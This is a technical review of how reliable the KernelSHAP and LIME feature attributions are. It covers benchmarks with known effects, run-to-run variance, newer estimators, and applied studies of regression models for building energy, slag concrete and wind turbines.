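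Dependence between features also contributed to the mismatch. The simulated credit score was calculated from features such as late payments, so the true effect of a late payment included its effect on the credit score. A network that receives the credit score as a separate input need not attribute that part of the effect to the late payment. When the researchers made the features independent, LIME's average rank correlation rose by about 0.2 and it became good at identifying the top three features.

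John, one of the simulated applicants, was married, which slightly raised his chance of approval in the formula, but SHAP gave his marriage a negative attribution. A below-average value can't explain the negative sign, because a married applicant is above average on that feature. Either the network had learned the wrong effect or SHAP had explained the network wrongly, and we can't tell which by comparing the explanation with the data alone. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

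### Newer tests with real-valued outputs

Hammer and colleagues trained neural networks on three kinds of synthetic data with continuous outcomes, then explained the networks' predictions with LIME and SHAP. The data came from XAI-Bench, a benchmark with known feature effects. The table gives averages over ten runs. The error is roughly the squared difference between the attributions and the model's local slopes, and the random column uses random numbers as attributions.

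| Function | Slope error: LIME | SHAP | Random | Correlation with Shapley values: LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Nonlinear | 0.43 | 1.61 | 6.00 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Piecewise | 3.20 | 4.38 | 8.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

SHAP doesn't estimate slopes, so its larger errors on the nonlinear and piecewise functions aren't evidence against it. LIME's errors on these functions are more informative because LIME does estimate slopes, though it averages them over a neighbourhood. The piecewise function is made up of flat steps, so its slope is zero at almost every point but not on average. LIME can therefore estimate the average slope correctly and still be wrong about the slope at the point being explained.

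Correlation with Shapley values should suit SHAP better, but SHAP barely beat random numbers on the nonlinear function. This could be a serious error by SHAP, or it could reflect another difference in targets. For example, the benchmark's Shapley values may be conditional, or they may describe the original function instead of the trained network. Which method scores better depends on the measure. On a third measure, based on how the output changes when features are altered, SHAP beat LIME on the piecewise function by 0.86 to 0.79.

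Hammer and colleagues proposed their own method, a network that produces a linear formula for each input. Its slope errors were 0.00, 0.09 and 0.13, far below LIME's on the harder functions. But they trained the network with a penalty for formulas that don't match its outputs at nearby points. That penalty is almost the same as the slope error, so low errors were to be expected.

One experiment in *φ-Table* (2025), a study of SHAP summaries for whole models, uses the features from seven real regression datasets, including air quality and bike rentals. It generates the outcome from a known function with linear, curved and interaction terms. The features keep their real dependence on one another, whereas synthetic features are usually simpler. The model is a random forest trained on these outcomes, so a mismatch between the SHAP summary and the known function can still come from the forest.

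Some benchmarks have no formula that gives the true feature effects. For three synthetic classification tasks, only published rankings of the features were available, so *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) assigned its own importance values of 4, 2, 1 and 0 in one task and 3, 3, 1 and 0 in the other two. The values 10, 2, 1 and 0 would have fitted the first ranking equally well. Any score that depends on the size of the attributions, not just their order, partly reflects this choice.

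### Scores that need no known answer

Nobody knows the correct attributions for most real models, so researchers use substitute scores. These usually measure how much the output changes when researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest. Such scores can favour methods that alter inputs in the same way as the test does, as in the life-expectancy experiment by Han and colleagues.

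*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. It often scored 0.98 to 1.00 on a faithfulness metric that also alters features and records the change, while KernelSHAP's averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The researchers attribute the near-perfect scores to the similarity between feature ablation and the metric.

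KernelSHAP also had only 200 samples per explanation, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. With 1,776 features, the regression has far more unknowns than equations, so it can't determine the Shapley values. Low scores under these conditions don't show how KernelSHAP would do with enough samples.

Rahnama and colleagues also calculated a deletion score, which adds up the changes in the output as the top-ranked features are replaced. On the linear regressions, the score averaged 244 for LIME, 249 for KernelSHAP and 243 for permutation importance, so it hardly distinguished methods whose rank correlations with the truth ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Because the changes are in the units of the real-valued output, a dataset with large outputs can dominate the average. One of the 20 datasets, with scores above 2,200, accounts for almost half of each total.

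## How much the explanations vary when they are run again

KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so running either method twice on the same prediction can produce two different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a classifier rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. One KernelSHAP run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. Over five runs, the attribution for existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and the feature's rank ranged from 2nd to 11th out of 16.

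This applicant is an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Where the randomness enters

KernelSHAP samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate. It also averages over background rows, which users often draw at random from a much larger training set. SHAP's tutorials commonly use 100 background rows. LIME draws random neighbours of the instance being explained. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, warn that with few samples or a narrow neighbourhood, LIME can give a feature a positive effect in one run and a negative effect in the next.

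KernelSHAP averages the results for single background rows. When the rows are drawn at random, the standard deviation of this average is the standard deviation of the single-row results divided by the square root of the number of rows. In the insurance example with the wider background, the single-row attributions of feature 2 average 12 and have a standard deviation of 17.5. The standard deviation of the KernelSHAP attribution is therefore about 2.5 with 50 rows and 1.2 with 200.

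### Interactions and sampled coalitions

The scatter from sampled coalitions depends on how the features interact. In the order example, the cost was 1 euro with neither feature, 3 with the price alone, 2 with the quantity alone and 6 with both, which gave Shapley values of 3 for price and 2 for quantity. KernelSHAP would simply try both single-feature coalitions here, but suppose it drew ten at random and got the price alone six times and the quantity alone four times. The regression would then return 2.8 for price and 2.2 for quantity. For any sample that contains both coalitions,

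$$\hat\phi_{\text{price}} = 2 + 2 \times (\text{share of draws with the quantity alone}) .$$

Price adds 2 euros by itself, and the interaction adds another 2 euros, which the regression splits according to the shares in the sample. With $n$ draws, the attribution has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ euros, or 0.32 after 10 draws and 0.16 after 40. Without the interaction, any sample containing both coalitions would give the exact attribution.

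The same holds with more features. How much KernelSHAP's estimates vary between runs depends on how far the coalition values lie from the best additive formula. If the formula fits them exactly, the estimates don't vary once the sample determines all the coefficients. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) also proved in *Shapley Values* that the errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows.

That settled a question Covert and Lee had left open in 2021. KernelSHAP's solution inverts a matrix that itself depends on the sample, which makes its variance hard to derive. Covert and Lee therefore built an unbiased version that uses the exact matrix $A$ in place of the sampled $\hat A$. This is possible because $A$ depends only on how often each pair of features appears together, not on the model. The covariance of the estimates is then

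$$\frac1n\, C\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z\,v(Z)\big)\,C^\top ,$$

where $Z$ is the vector of switches for a random coalition and $C$ is a fixed matrix that depends only on the number of features.

The unbiased version is easier to analyse but much noisier, especially when outputs are far from zero. For the same ten draws, it returns 3.5 for price and 1.5 for quantity. Adding a fixed fee of 100 euros to every order changes these values to 23.5 and −18.5. KernelSHAP still returns 2.8 and 2.2, because it subtracts $v(\varnothing)$ from every coalition's value before fitting. Anyone who uses the unbiased version on prices should do the same subtraction first.

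On four classification datasets, the unbiased version of KernelSHAP needed 24 to about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. Covert and Lee concluded that people should keep using the original, whose bias was negligible.

### Why pairing helps

Covert and Lee also found that sampling each coalition together with its complement cut the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14. In the order example, the complement of "price alone" is "quantity alone", so pairing makes both shares exactly one half and removes the error.

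Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works in general. Shapley values depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. For the order,

$$\phi_{\text{price}} = \tfrac12\big[(6-1) + (3-2)\big] = 3 .$$

Pairing each coalition with its complement cancels whatever the two have in common, such as the fixed fee. Without pairing, the sample may contain one but not the other, and the common part then adds noise. Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features.

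### A few extreme outputs

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives a bound on the variance of MSR, a simpler estimator that averages coalition values without a regression. The variance is at most the square of the largest coalition value, divided by the number of samples and multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The bound therefore depends on the range of the output. With ten features and 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is at most 0.025 for a probability and at most 25,000 euros for prices of up to 1 million euros. If the output has no known limit, the bound can't be calculated in advance.

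Changing the unit does not affect the relative error. Problems arise when a few outputs are far larger than the rest, because least squares minimises squared errors. An error 100 times as large therefore counts 10,000 times as much.

Suppose LIME samples 5,000 flats and uses no binning or distance weights. Their sizes have a mean of 60 square metres and a standard deviation of 20, and the model's price rises by 5,000 euros per square metre. One sampled flat of 120 square metres has an unusual combination of features, and the model's output for it is 50 million euros above that trend. This sample raises the fitted slope by 1,500 euros, to 6,500 euros per square metre, and the next run may not contain a sample like it. If the output were a probability, one sample of the same size could shift the slope by at most 0.00003 per square metre.

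Background rows cause the same problem for KernelSHAP. In the penthouse example, one very expensive flat in a hundred made the attributions for a 300,000-euro flat sum to −100,000. If a large training set has the same share of penthouses, a random draw of 50 background rows has a 60% chance of containing none. The attributions then sum to +100,000, whereas with one penthouse they sum to −300,000. No draw of 50 rows gives −100,000. The user would need about 40,000 rows to reduce the standard deviation of this sum to 10,000 euros.

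### Deciding when to stop

KernelSHAP originally gave users no indication of how many samples they needed, so Covert and Lee added a convergence test. While the algorithm collects samples, it also calculates separate estimates from small batches of size $m$ and measures how much they vary. Since the variance falls in proportion to the sample size, the covariance after $n$ samples is roughly

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_n) \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_m) .$$

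The algorithm stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen share, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If the attributions for a flat run from −20,000 to +80,000 euros, it stops when the largest standard deviation falls below 1,000 euros. It can also forecast how many samples it will need. If the standard deviation is 3,000 euros after 2,000 samples, reaching 1,000 euros takes nine times as many samples, or 18,000 in total. In Covert and Lee's experiments, these forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate with more samples.

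The test has two weaknesses that matter for real-valued outputs. If the sample hasn't yet included a rare coalition with a very large output, the batches agree and the algorithm stops too early. The test also treats the value function as known, so it doesn't detect variation from the choice of background rows. In the penthouse example, the coalition estimates could converge to attributions with the wrong total.

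### Faster estimators

Covert and Lee's $1/n$ rate describes what happens as the sample grows, but doesn't guarantee a given accuracy for a given number of samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) provides such a guarantee for a modified method, Leverage SHAP. It samples coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the result. For this regression, the scores make every coalition size equally likely. With ten features, Leverage SHAP picks each of the nine sizes 11% of the time, while KernelSHAP picks size one 20% of the time and size five 7%.

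With $d$ features, a number of coalitions roughly proportional to $d\log d + d/\epsilon$ is enough to bring the regression's squared error within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum, with a probability that the user can set. The attributions then satisfy

$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive formula fits the coalition values, relative to how much the attributions differ from one another. Changing the output's unit doesn't change $\gamma$, so the guarantee applies to prices as well as probabilities. But strong interactions make $\gamma$ large, and in Musco and Witter's experiments every regression-based method became less accurate as $\gamma$ grew. Tyler Chen and colleagues later proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP.

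Musco and Witter tested the methods on tree models, whose Shapley values another algorithm can calculate exactly. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the overall size of the attributions. These percentages are calculated from Musco and Witter's mean squared errors over 100 runs with ten coalitions per feature. The library version of KernelSHAP pairs coalitions and avoids drawing the same one twice.

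| Data | Basic KernelSHAP | Library version | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 17% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Adult census incomes | 24% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 34% | 15% | 12% |

Ten coalitions per feature is a very small sample. The California data have eight features, so KernelSHAP's default settings would cover all 254 coalitions and leave no sampling error. The improvement matters more for models that have many features or need a lot of compute for each prediction.

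OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses regression to fit only the part of the value function that affects Shapley values. It trains a tree model on the sampled coalitions to find the most important interactions, then includes them in the regression. Unlike methods that return the tree model's Shapley values, OddSHAP converges to the exact Shapley values even if the tree model is wrong.

With about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of 11 estimators across eight tasks. On a crime dataset with 101 features and a real-valued output, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP, 5.3 for the uncorrected tree model and 36 for MSR. However, a method that fits all interactions of up to three features was slightly more accurate on real-estate prices, and another estimator did better on the text and image classifiers.

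*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) combines pairing with a sampler that never repeats a coalition. It also proposes two bootstrap methods that estimate the remaining variance by resampling the coalitions already drawn.

Stadler and colleagues replaced most of LIME's random sampling with planned samples. They used experimental design theory to choose a few points around the instance that best determine the slope, then added small random shifts to get as many samples as they wanted. They compared this with ordinary LIME on a regression model with one feature, at 11 points, with 100 runs of ten samples each. Ordinary LIME fitted the curve worse on average at almost every point. They did not measure the variation between runs, and a smooth curve with one feature is an easy case.

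### KernelSHAP and LIME against a noise floor

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much KernelSHAP and LIME explanations vary between repeated runs before testing whether a change in the data affected them. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars and explained the predicted probability for 120 people. KernelSHAP ran three times per person, with 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows. LIME ran five times per person, with 5,000 samples and no binning.

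Rerunning KernelSHAP changed the attribution for age by a median of 0.09% of the total absolute attribution, compared with 0.44% for LIME. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

Patel then sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins and gave the unchanged model the midpoint of each person's bin. With three bins of equal width, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under 41. The table shows how much this changed the attribution for age, as a multiple of the change from running the method again.

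| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Binning changed KernelSHAP's attributions by more than the noise floor in all six conditions, but it did so for LIME in only two. The change can be smaller than the noise floor because Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, whereas the noise floor compares runs with different draws. Across these conditions, LIME's attributions for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's.

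Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age is equivalent to explaining a person with the binned age against a background with binned ages. The exact Shapley values therefore change, and KernelSHAP is precise enough to show the change, so its larger response doesn't mean it is less reliable. LIME may respond less because a straight line smooths over the steps between bins.

KernelSHAP also used more computation in the comparison. Its 1,500 coalitions with 40 rows each take 60,000 model evaluations, 12 times LIME's 5,000. If LIME's scatter falls with the square root of the sample size, 60,000 samples would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5, which would remove most of the difference between the two methods.

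The top three features were typically the same before and after binning, so someone checking only those features would usually have noticed no change. The model's predicted class also changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bins, the class stayed the same and the change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age was larger than 95% of its run-to-run changes.

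### Rerunning compared with retraining

Retraining the model can change an explanation much more than rerunning the explainer. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran KernelSHAP 20 times, with a new random background each time, on one neural network that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. They then trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting point. For each of the 435 pairs of features, they checked whether the order of importance reversed in more than 10% of runs.

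| What changed between runs | Pairs with unstable order |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's random draws, 50 background rows | 11% |
| KernelSHAP's random draws, 200 background rows | 4% |
| The trained network | 87% |

Two measurements of tumour size, the worst perimeter and the worst area, never swapped ranks when only KernelSHAP's samples changed, but did so in 40% of cases across the retrained networks. The two carry nearly the same information, so different networks can rely on either one. KernelSHAP may describe each network correctly, and more samples wouldn't remove the differences between networks. To learn which measurement matters in general, rather than in one network, a user has to compare several networks.

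Hwang and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on four datasets and found that the main source of disagreement depended on the dataset. On the two small ones, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning KernelSHAP. On the two with about 45,000 rows each, rerunning KernelSHAP caused more. The tumour result fits the pattern for small datasets, so its ratio of 87 to 11 shouldn't be applied to large ones.

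### More background rows

The most unstable explanations in Hwang and colleagues' study were for a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments. With 100 background rows, two runs disagreed on the most important feature in 43% of comparisons. The model has only ten features, and KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 coalitions covered every subset of them, so this disagreement came from differences in the background rows. On the two small datasets, runs disagreed in 4% and 6% of comparisons.

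The attributions changed little in absolute terms. Few borrowers in the data fall behind, which probably makes many attributions small and so close together that tiny shifts reorder them. The average distance between two lists of attributions would, on its own, have made these explanations look stable. High confidence didn't guarantee stable rankings. For several models of the borrowers, rankings varied at least as much when the predicted probability was near 0 or 1 as when it was near one half.

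Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed from 49% to 19%. In a diabetes dataset with eight features, using all 313 training rows removed the disagreement because nothing random was left. In a credit dataset with 16 features, even with all 790 training rows, the top three still differed in about 9 to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, because KernelSHAP could evaluate only 1,024 of the 65,534 coalitions. Users whose data has many features therefore need more coalitions as well as more rows.

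Feature selection adds to the instability when there are hundreds of features. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues had KernelSHAP select ten features per explanation. The top three differed in about 80% of comparisons between runs, often because one run had dropped a feature that another ranked highly.

Patel, Caraker et al. and Hwang et al. all studied classifiers, and Patel and Hwang et al. explained probabilities, so their percentages don't show how often explanations of prices or energies change. The tests of Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP included unbounded outputs, but they measured the distance from exact Shapley values for a fixed background. A user with a real-valued model can measure the scatter by running KernelSHAP several times with the same background, then several times with a new background each time. If the explanations vary much only in the second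 set of runs, sampling more coalitions won't help stabilize them.

### Stable but wrong

More samples bring an estimate closer to the quantity the method calculates, but don't change that quantity. In the electricity bill example, KernelSHAP attributes the same misleading 10 euros to the cold month on every run. A fixed random seed doesn't even reduce the sampling error, because it repeats the same draw.

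The usual checks on an explanation don't measure its stability. In Patel's experiment, KernelSHAP's attributions summed to the correct total on every run because the method constrains them to. LIME's median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 whether or not the ages were binned, even though the coarsest bins clearly changed its coefficients.

Summarising the background can make explanations more repeatable but less accurate. K-means replaces the training rows with a few cluster centres, which are almost the same on every run. But the model's average output over the centres can differ from its average over the rows, as it did when a single average row replaced the background in the insurance example. Hwang and colleagues used a decision tree on the borrower dataset to compare explanations from 100 background points with those from the full training data. The top three features differed from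 the full-data result in 6% of cases with randomly drawn rows and in 89% with K-means, even though K-means gave more consistent explanations from run to run.

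## What applied regression studies found

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) is the applied study that comes closest to comparing explanations for regression and classification. It applied LIME and KernelSHAP to two neural networks, one that detects faults in a power system and one that predicts the logarithm of a building's energy use. The explanations were less stable for regression, but the way the study encoded one feature probably explains much of the gap.

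### Power faults and building energy

The two tasks differed in much more than the output.

| | Fault detection | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 12,001 | 2,503 |
| Inputs | three currents, three voltages | age, floors, floor area, and four on/off columns for building type |
| Hidden layers | 2 (192 neurons) | 3 (448 neurons) |
| Performance on test data | 99% correct | $R^2$ of 0.67 |
| LIME's surrogate | logistic regression | ridge regression |

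Nanduri and colleagues evaluated LIME on two measures, fidelity and stability. Fidelity was the surrogate's $R^2$ on the samples around an instance, averaged over the test cases. To measure stability, they explained the same instance ten times and calculated how far the coefficients strayed from their average. LIME worked well on the fault detector and gave very consistent coefficients, while on the energy model it fitted poorly and varied more for some buildings. They reported these results only in words, so we can't tell whether the gap was large.

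The two $R^2$ values are also hard to compare because the surrogates differ. A logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, as a classifier's probability does, so it can fit where a straight line can't.

They do give figures for SHAP, and they repeated both tasks with random forests.

| Model | Fidelity: faults | Fidelity: energy | Stability: faults | Stability: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.719 |
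| Random forest | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.982 |

Fidelity here means that the attributions sum to the model's output. KernelSHAP enforces this sum, so a near-perfect score is no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

One of the fault detector's mistakes also shows how little we can learn about the model from the score. The network wrongly predicted about 0, "no fault". The attributions start from an average output of 0.445 and sum to that prediction, so the explanation did reproduce the network's output, although Nanduri and colleagues take this case as a sign that explanations may not reproduce the model's decision.

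To measure SHAP's stability, the researchers changed each input slightly and recalculated the attributions, rather than comparing repeated runs. A score of 0.719 means that the attributions moved by 28% of their average size, compared with 0.2% for the fault detector. For the random forests, the changes were 1.8% and 1.3%. If a real-valued output were enough to make explanations unstable, the random forest's explanations should have been unstable too.

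### Buildings with two types

The four on/off columns for building type are a more likely cause. Exactly one of them is on for a real building, but KernelSHAP treats them as separate features. When it keeps the "residential" column of a residential building and takes the other columns from a background row, 42% of the background rows produce a building with two types. *RelShap* measured the same problem in a loan example where age determines life stage. In that example, 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions were impossible, and the attribution for life stage grew with the model's arbitrary response to them.

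In the energy network, the average absolute attribution was 2.40 for "residential", 2.38 for "commercial" and 0.51 for floor area. Nanduri and colleagues conclude that building type matters most to the network. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the network adds a fixed amount $w$ to its output when a column is on. If the column is on in a share $p$ of buildings, its average absolute Shapley value is

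$$2p(1-p)\,w .$$

The buildings are 58.4% residential and 35.2% commercial, so $w$ is about 4.9 for the first column and 5.2 for the second. Both values are probably positive, because the two columns have opposite signs in both of the energy predictions shown in detail. If so, changing a building from residential to commercial removes 4.9 and adds 5.2, a net change of only 0.3. Floor area may therefore affect the network's predictions more than which of the two main types a building is. Floor area did rank first in the random forest.

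The same estimate could account for the low stability score. Nanduri and colleagues don't say how much they changed the input, but they mention small variations in building type, which suggests that they added noise to the on/off columns. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in those columns would change the attributions by about a quarter, close to the observed 28%. The output of a random forest that splits such a column halfway between 0 and 1 would hardly change, and the fault data have no such columns. This is a reconstruction that they did not test. Treating building type as a single feature would be a simple test.

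The network itself was also inaccurate, with a typical error of 0.80 on the log scale (a factor of 2.2 if the logarithm is natural). Even a perfect explanation of the network would therefore not reliably show what drives energy use in real buildings.

In the project's last step, a language model receives the attributions and the fidelity and stability scores, then writes a five-point explanation for lay readers. The abstract calls the scores nearly perfect, but that description doesn't fit the 0.719 or what the fidelity score measures.

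*φ-Table* gives another reason to report fit and stability scores separately. It fits a linear summary to a whole model, using the features that SHAP ranks highest, and repeats this 20 times per dataset. On California house prices, the summary fitted moderately well, but its coefficients were the least stable of any dataset's. On aircraft-wing noise and concrete strength, the fit was also moderate, but the coefficients were stable.

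### The strength of alkali-activated slag

He, Li and Gong (2026), in *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration*, checked whether their KernelSHAP results depended on the number of background rows. They collected 3,053 compressive-strength measurements from 136 studies of alkali-activated slag, a cement substitute made from blast-furnace waste. Their main model was a Gaussian process, which predicts a smooth curve through the data. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.94 on test data when its inputs included slag chemistry.

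Because KernelSHAP was slow on its model, one applied regression study looked for the smallest background dataset that would be adequate. It tested 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows, each on ten random splits of the data, and averaged the absolute attributions over the test set. The rankings and sizes of the attributions barely changed with the number of rows. The difference between 150 and 200 rows was negligible, and the study used 200.

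This is good evidence that 200 rows were enough to rank features across the whole dataset, which is mostly what they wanted. It's much weaker evidence that 200 rows were enough to explain any single mixture. Suppose the attribution for water content is +10 megapascals (MPa) for half of the mixtures and −10 MPa for the other half. A different background might raise all of them by 2 MPa, to +12 and −8. The average absolute attribution would still be 10 MPa, although each attribution would have changed by 20%.

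The test also kept the number of sampled coalitions fixed. The largest version of the model has 23 features and thus 8.4 million possible coalitions, so scatter from sampling them could have remained at every background size.

The choice of features did change the results. In the seven-feature model, more coarse aggregate (gravel) slightly lowered the predicted strength, according to the SHAP values. When He and colleagues added more features, including the size of the test specimen, the effect became weakly positive. Laboratories test concrete with gravel in larger specimens, which tend to break at lower stress. Gravel content and specimen size had a correlation of 0.79, so the negative effect in the first model was probably due to specimen size rather than gravel.

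Signs also differed between models trained on the same features. Higher titanium and manganese oxide contents were associated with lower SHAP values in three of the models but higher values in the random forest. A background test on one model can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

He and colleagues also calculated accumulated local effects, which add up a model's average responses to small changes in one feature. The SHAP summary suggested that more alkali generally means more strength. The accumulated local effects showed that the benefit fades or reverses beyond some dose, and the model's predictions for silicate-activated pastes peaked at roughly 5 to 9% sodium oxide by weight of slag. An engineer who relied on the SHAP summary might have added too much alkali.

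### Wind turbines

Letzgus and Müller had a better benchmark, a simple physical model of how much power a wind turbine produces. They trained five kinds of model on data from four turbines, with wind speed, air density and turbulence as inputs. They then calculated Shapley values for the trained models and for the physical model, and correlated the two sets of values.

The correlation was 1.00 on every turbine for wind speed but ranged from 0.34 to 0.86 for turbulence. The lowest value came from the large neural network on one turbine, although that network predicted the turbine's output more accurately than any other model. Ten small networks trained on the same turbine's data from different random starting points had average correlations between 0.49 and 0.87.

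The researchers then tested whether these correlations were useful in practice. They trained models on three months of data or less and measured the errors over a full year. The error on held-out data from the training period correlated only weakly with the error over the year (0.26). Similarity to the physical model's Shapley values correlated more strongly (−0.63), and models with more similar values tended to make smaller errors.

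This is the strongest applied result in favour of Shapley values for regression, because they were calculated without using the year's errors. But it doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary. A network that behaves like the physical model will also make similar predictions, so comparing the predictions directly might have worked just as well.

Letzgus and Müller's test with known losses, in which the baseline with no misalignment did best, also shows how a good explanation can help in practice. They simulated turbines facing up to 15 degrees away from the wind, which reduces power by up to 10% at moderate wind speeds. One February reading was about 40 kilowatts above the turbine's usual output at that wind speed, and one September reading was about 100 kilowatts below it. Someone who saw only the output would have inspected the turbine in September. But the Shapley values attributed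 the September shortfall to the weather and showed that favourable weather in February had hidden a real misalignment.

The success depended on choosing the right comparison, and other methods can fail on the same task. In a later experiment with simulated misalignment, Letzgus and colleagues found that ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation systematically overestimated the losses. Explaining each range of the output separately brought the estimates much closer to the true losses.

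### When experts agree with an explanation

Outside such simulations, researchers have no known losses to check an explanation against, so they tend to ask whether it fits what experts already believe. He et al. regard the smoother patterns from the Gaussian process and the neural network as closer to the established understanding of slag, and they explain the changing sign for coarse aggregate by its correlation with specimen size. Both judgements are reasonable, but if researchers count agreement in favour of a method and attribute every disagreement to a confounder, no result could count against the method.

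A faithful explanation of a bad model should differ from what experts expect, and even a very accurate model may have learned something unphysical. Higgs and colleagues found this with a network that imitates the Lorenz-63 system, three equations used as a standard toy model of chaos. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate reference attributions from the physics. The network had an $R^2$ of 0.9999, yet its attributions could differ most from the references where its forecasts were best. An expert who rejected those attributions as unphysical might be blaming the explanation for what the network had learned.

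The opposite mistake is to accept a model because its explanation looks normal. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examined a classifier that predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, and proved mathematically that the model broke a physical rule. In the prediction that the paper examines, SHAP ranked the feature responsible for the violation last of four, at −0.12 on the log-odds scale. The value was correct, since the contribution was small, but an engineer reading the chart would have had no reason to look at that feature. A plot of SHAP values across many cases did expose another fault, a sharp drop in the values for shaking strength over one range where they should have risen.

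Letzgus and Müller recommend rejecting models whose Shapley values differ too much from the physical model's. This is sensible for anyone who needs reliable forecasts, but it makes agreement with the physical model's explanations even less informative, because researchers chose the remaining models for that agreement. This rule can also reject good models, because the physical model is a simplification that handles low wind speeds badly, and a trained model that corrects this will differ from it.

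Publication probably also filters out implausible explanations. A team whose SHAP chart contradicts established knowledge can retrain the model, change the features or leave the chart out, and few journals would ask about omitted charts. The number of published studies with plausible explanations is therefore a poor guide to how often KernelSHAP and LIME mislead people who use them on real-valued models.
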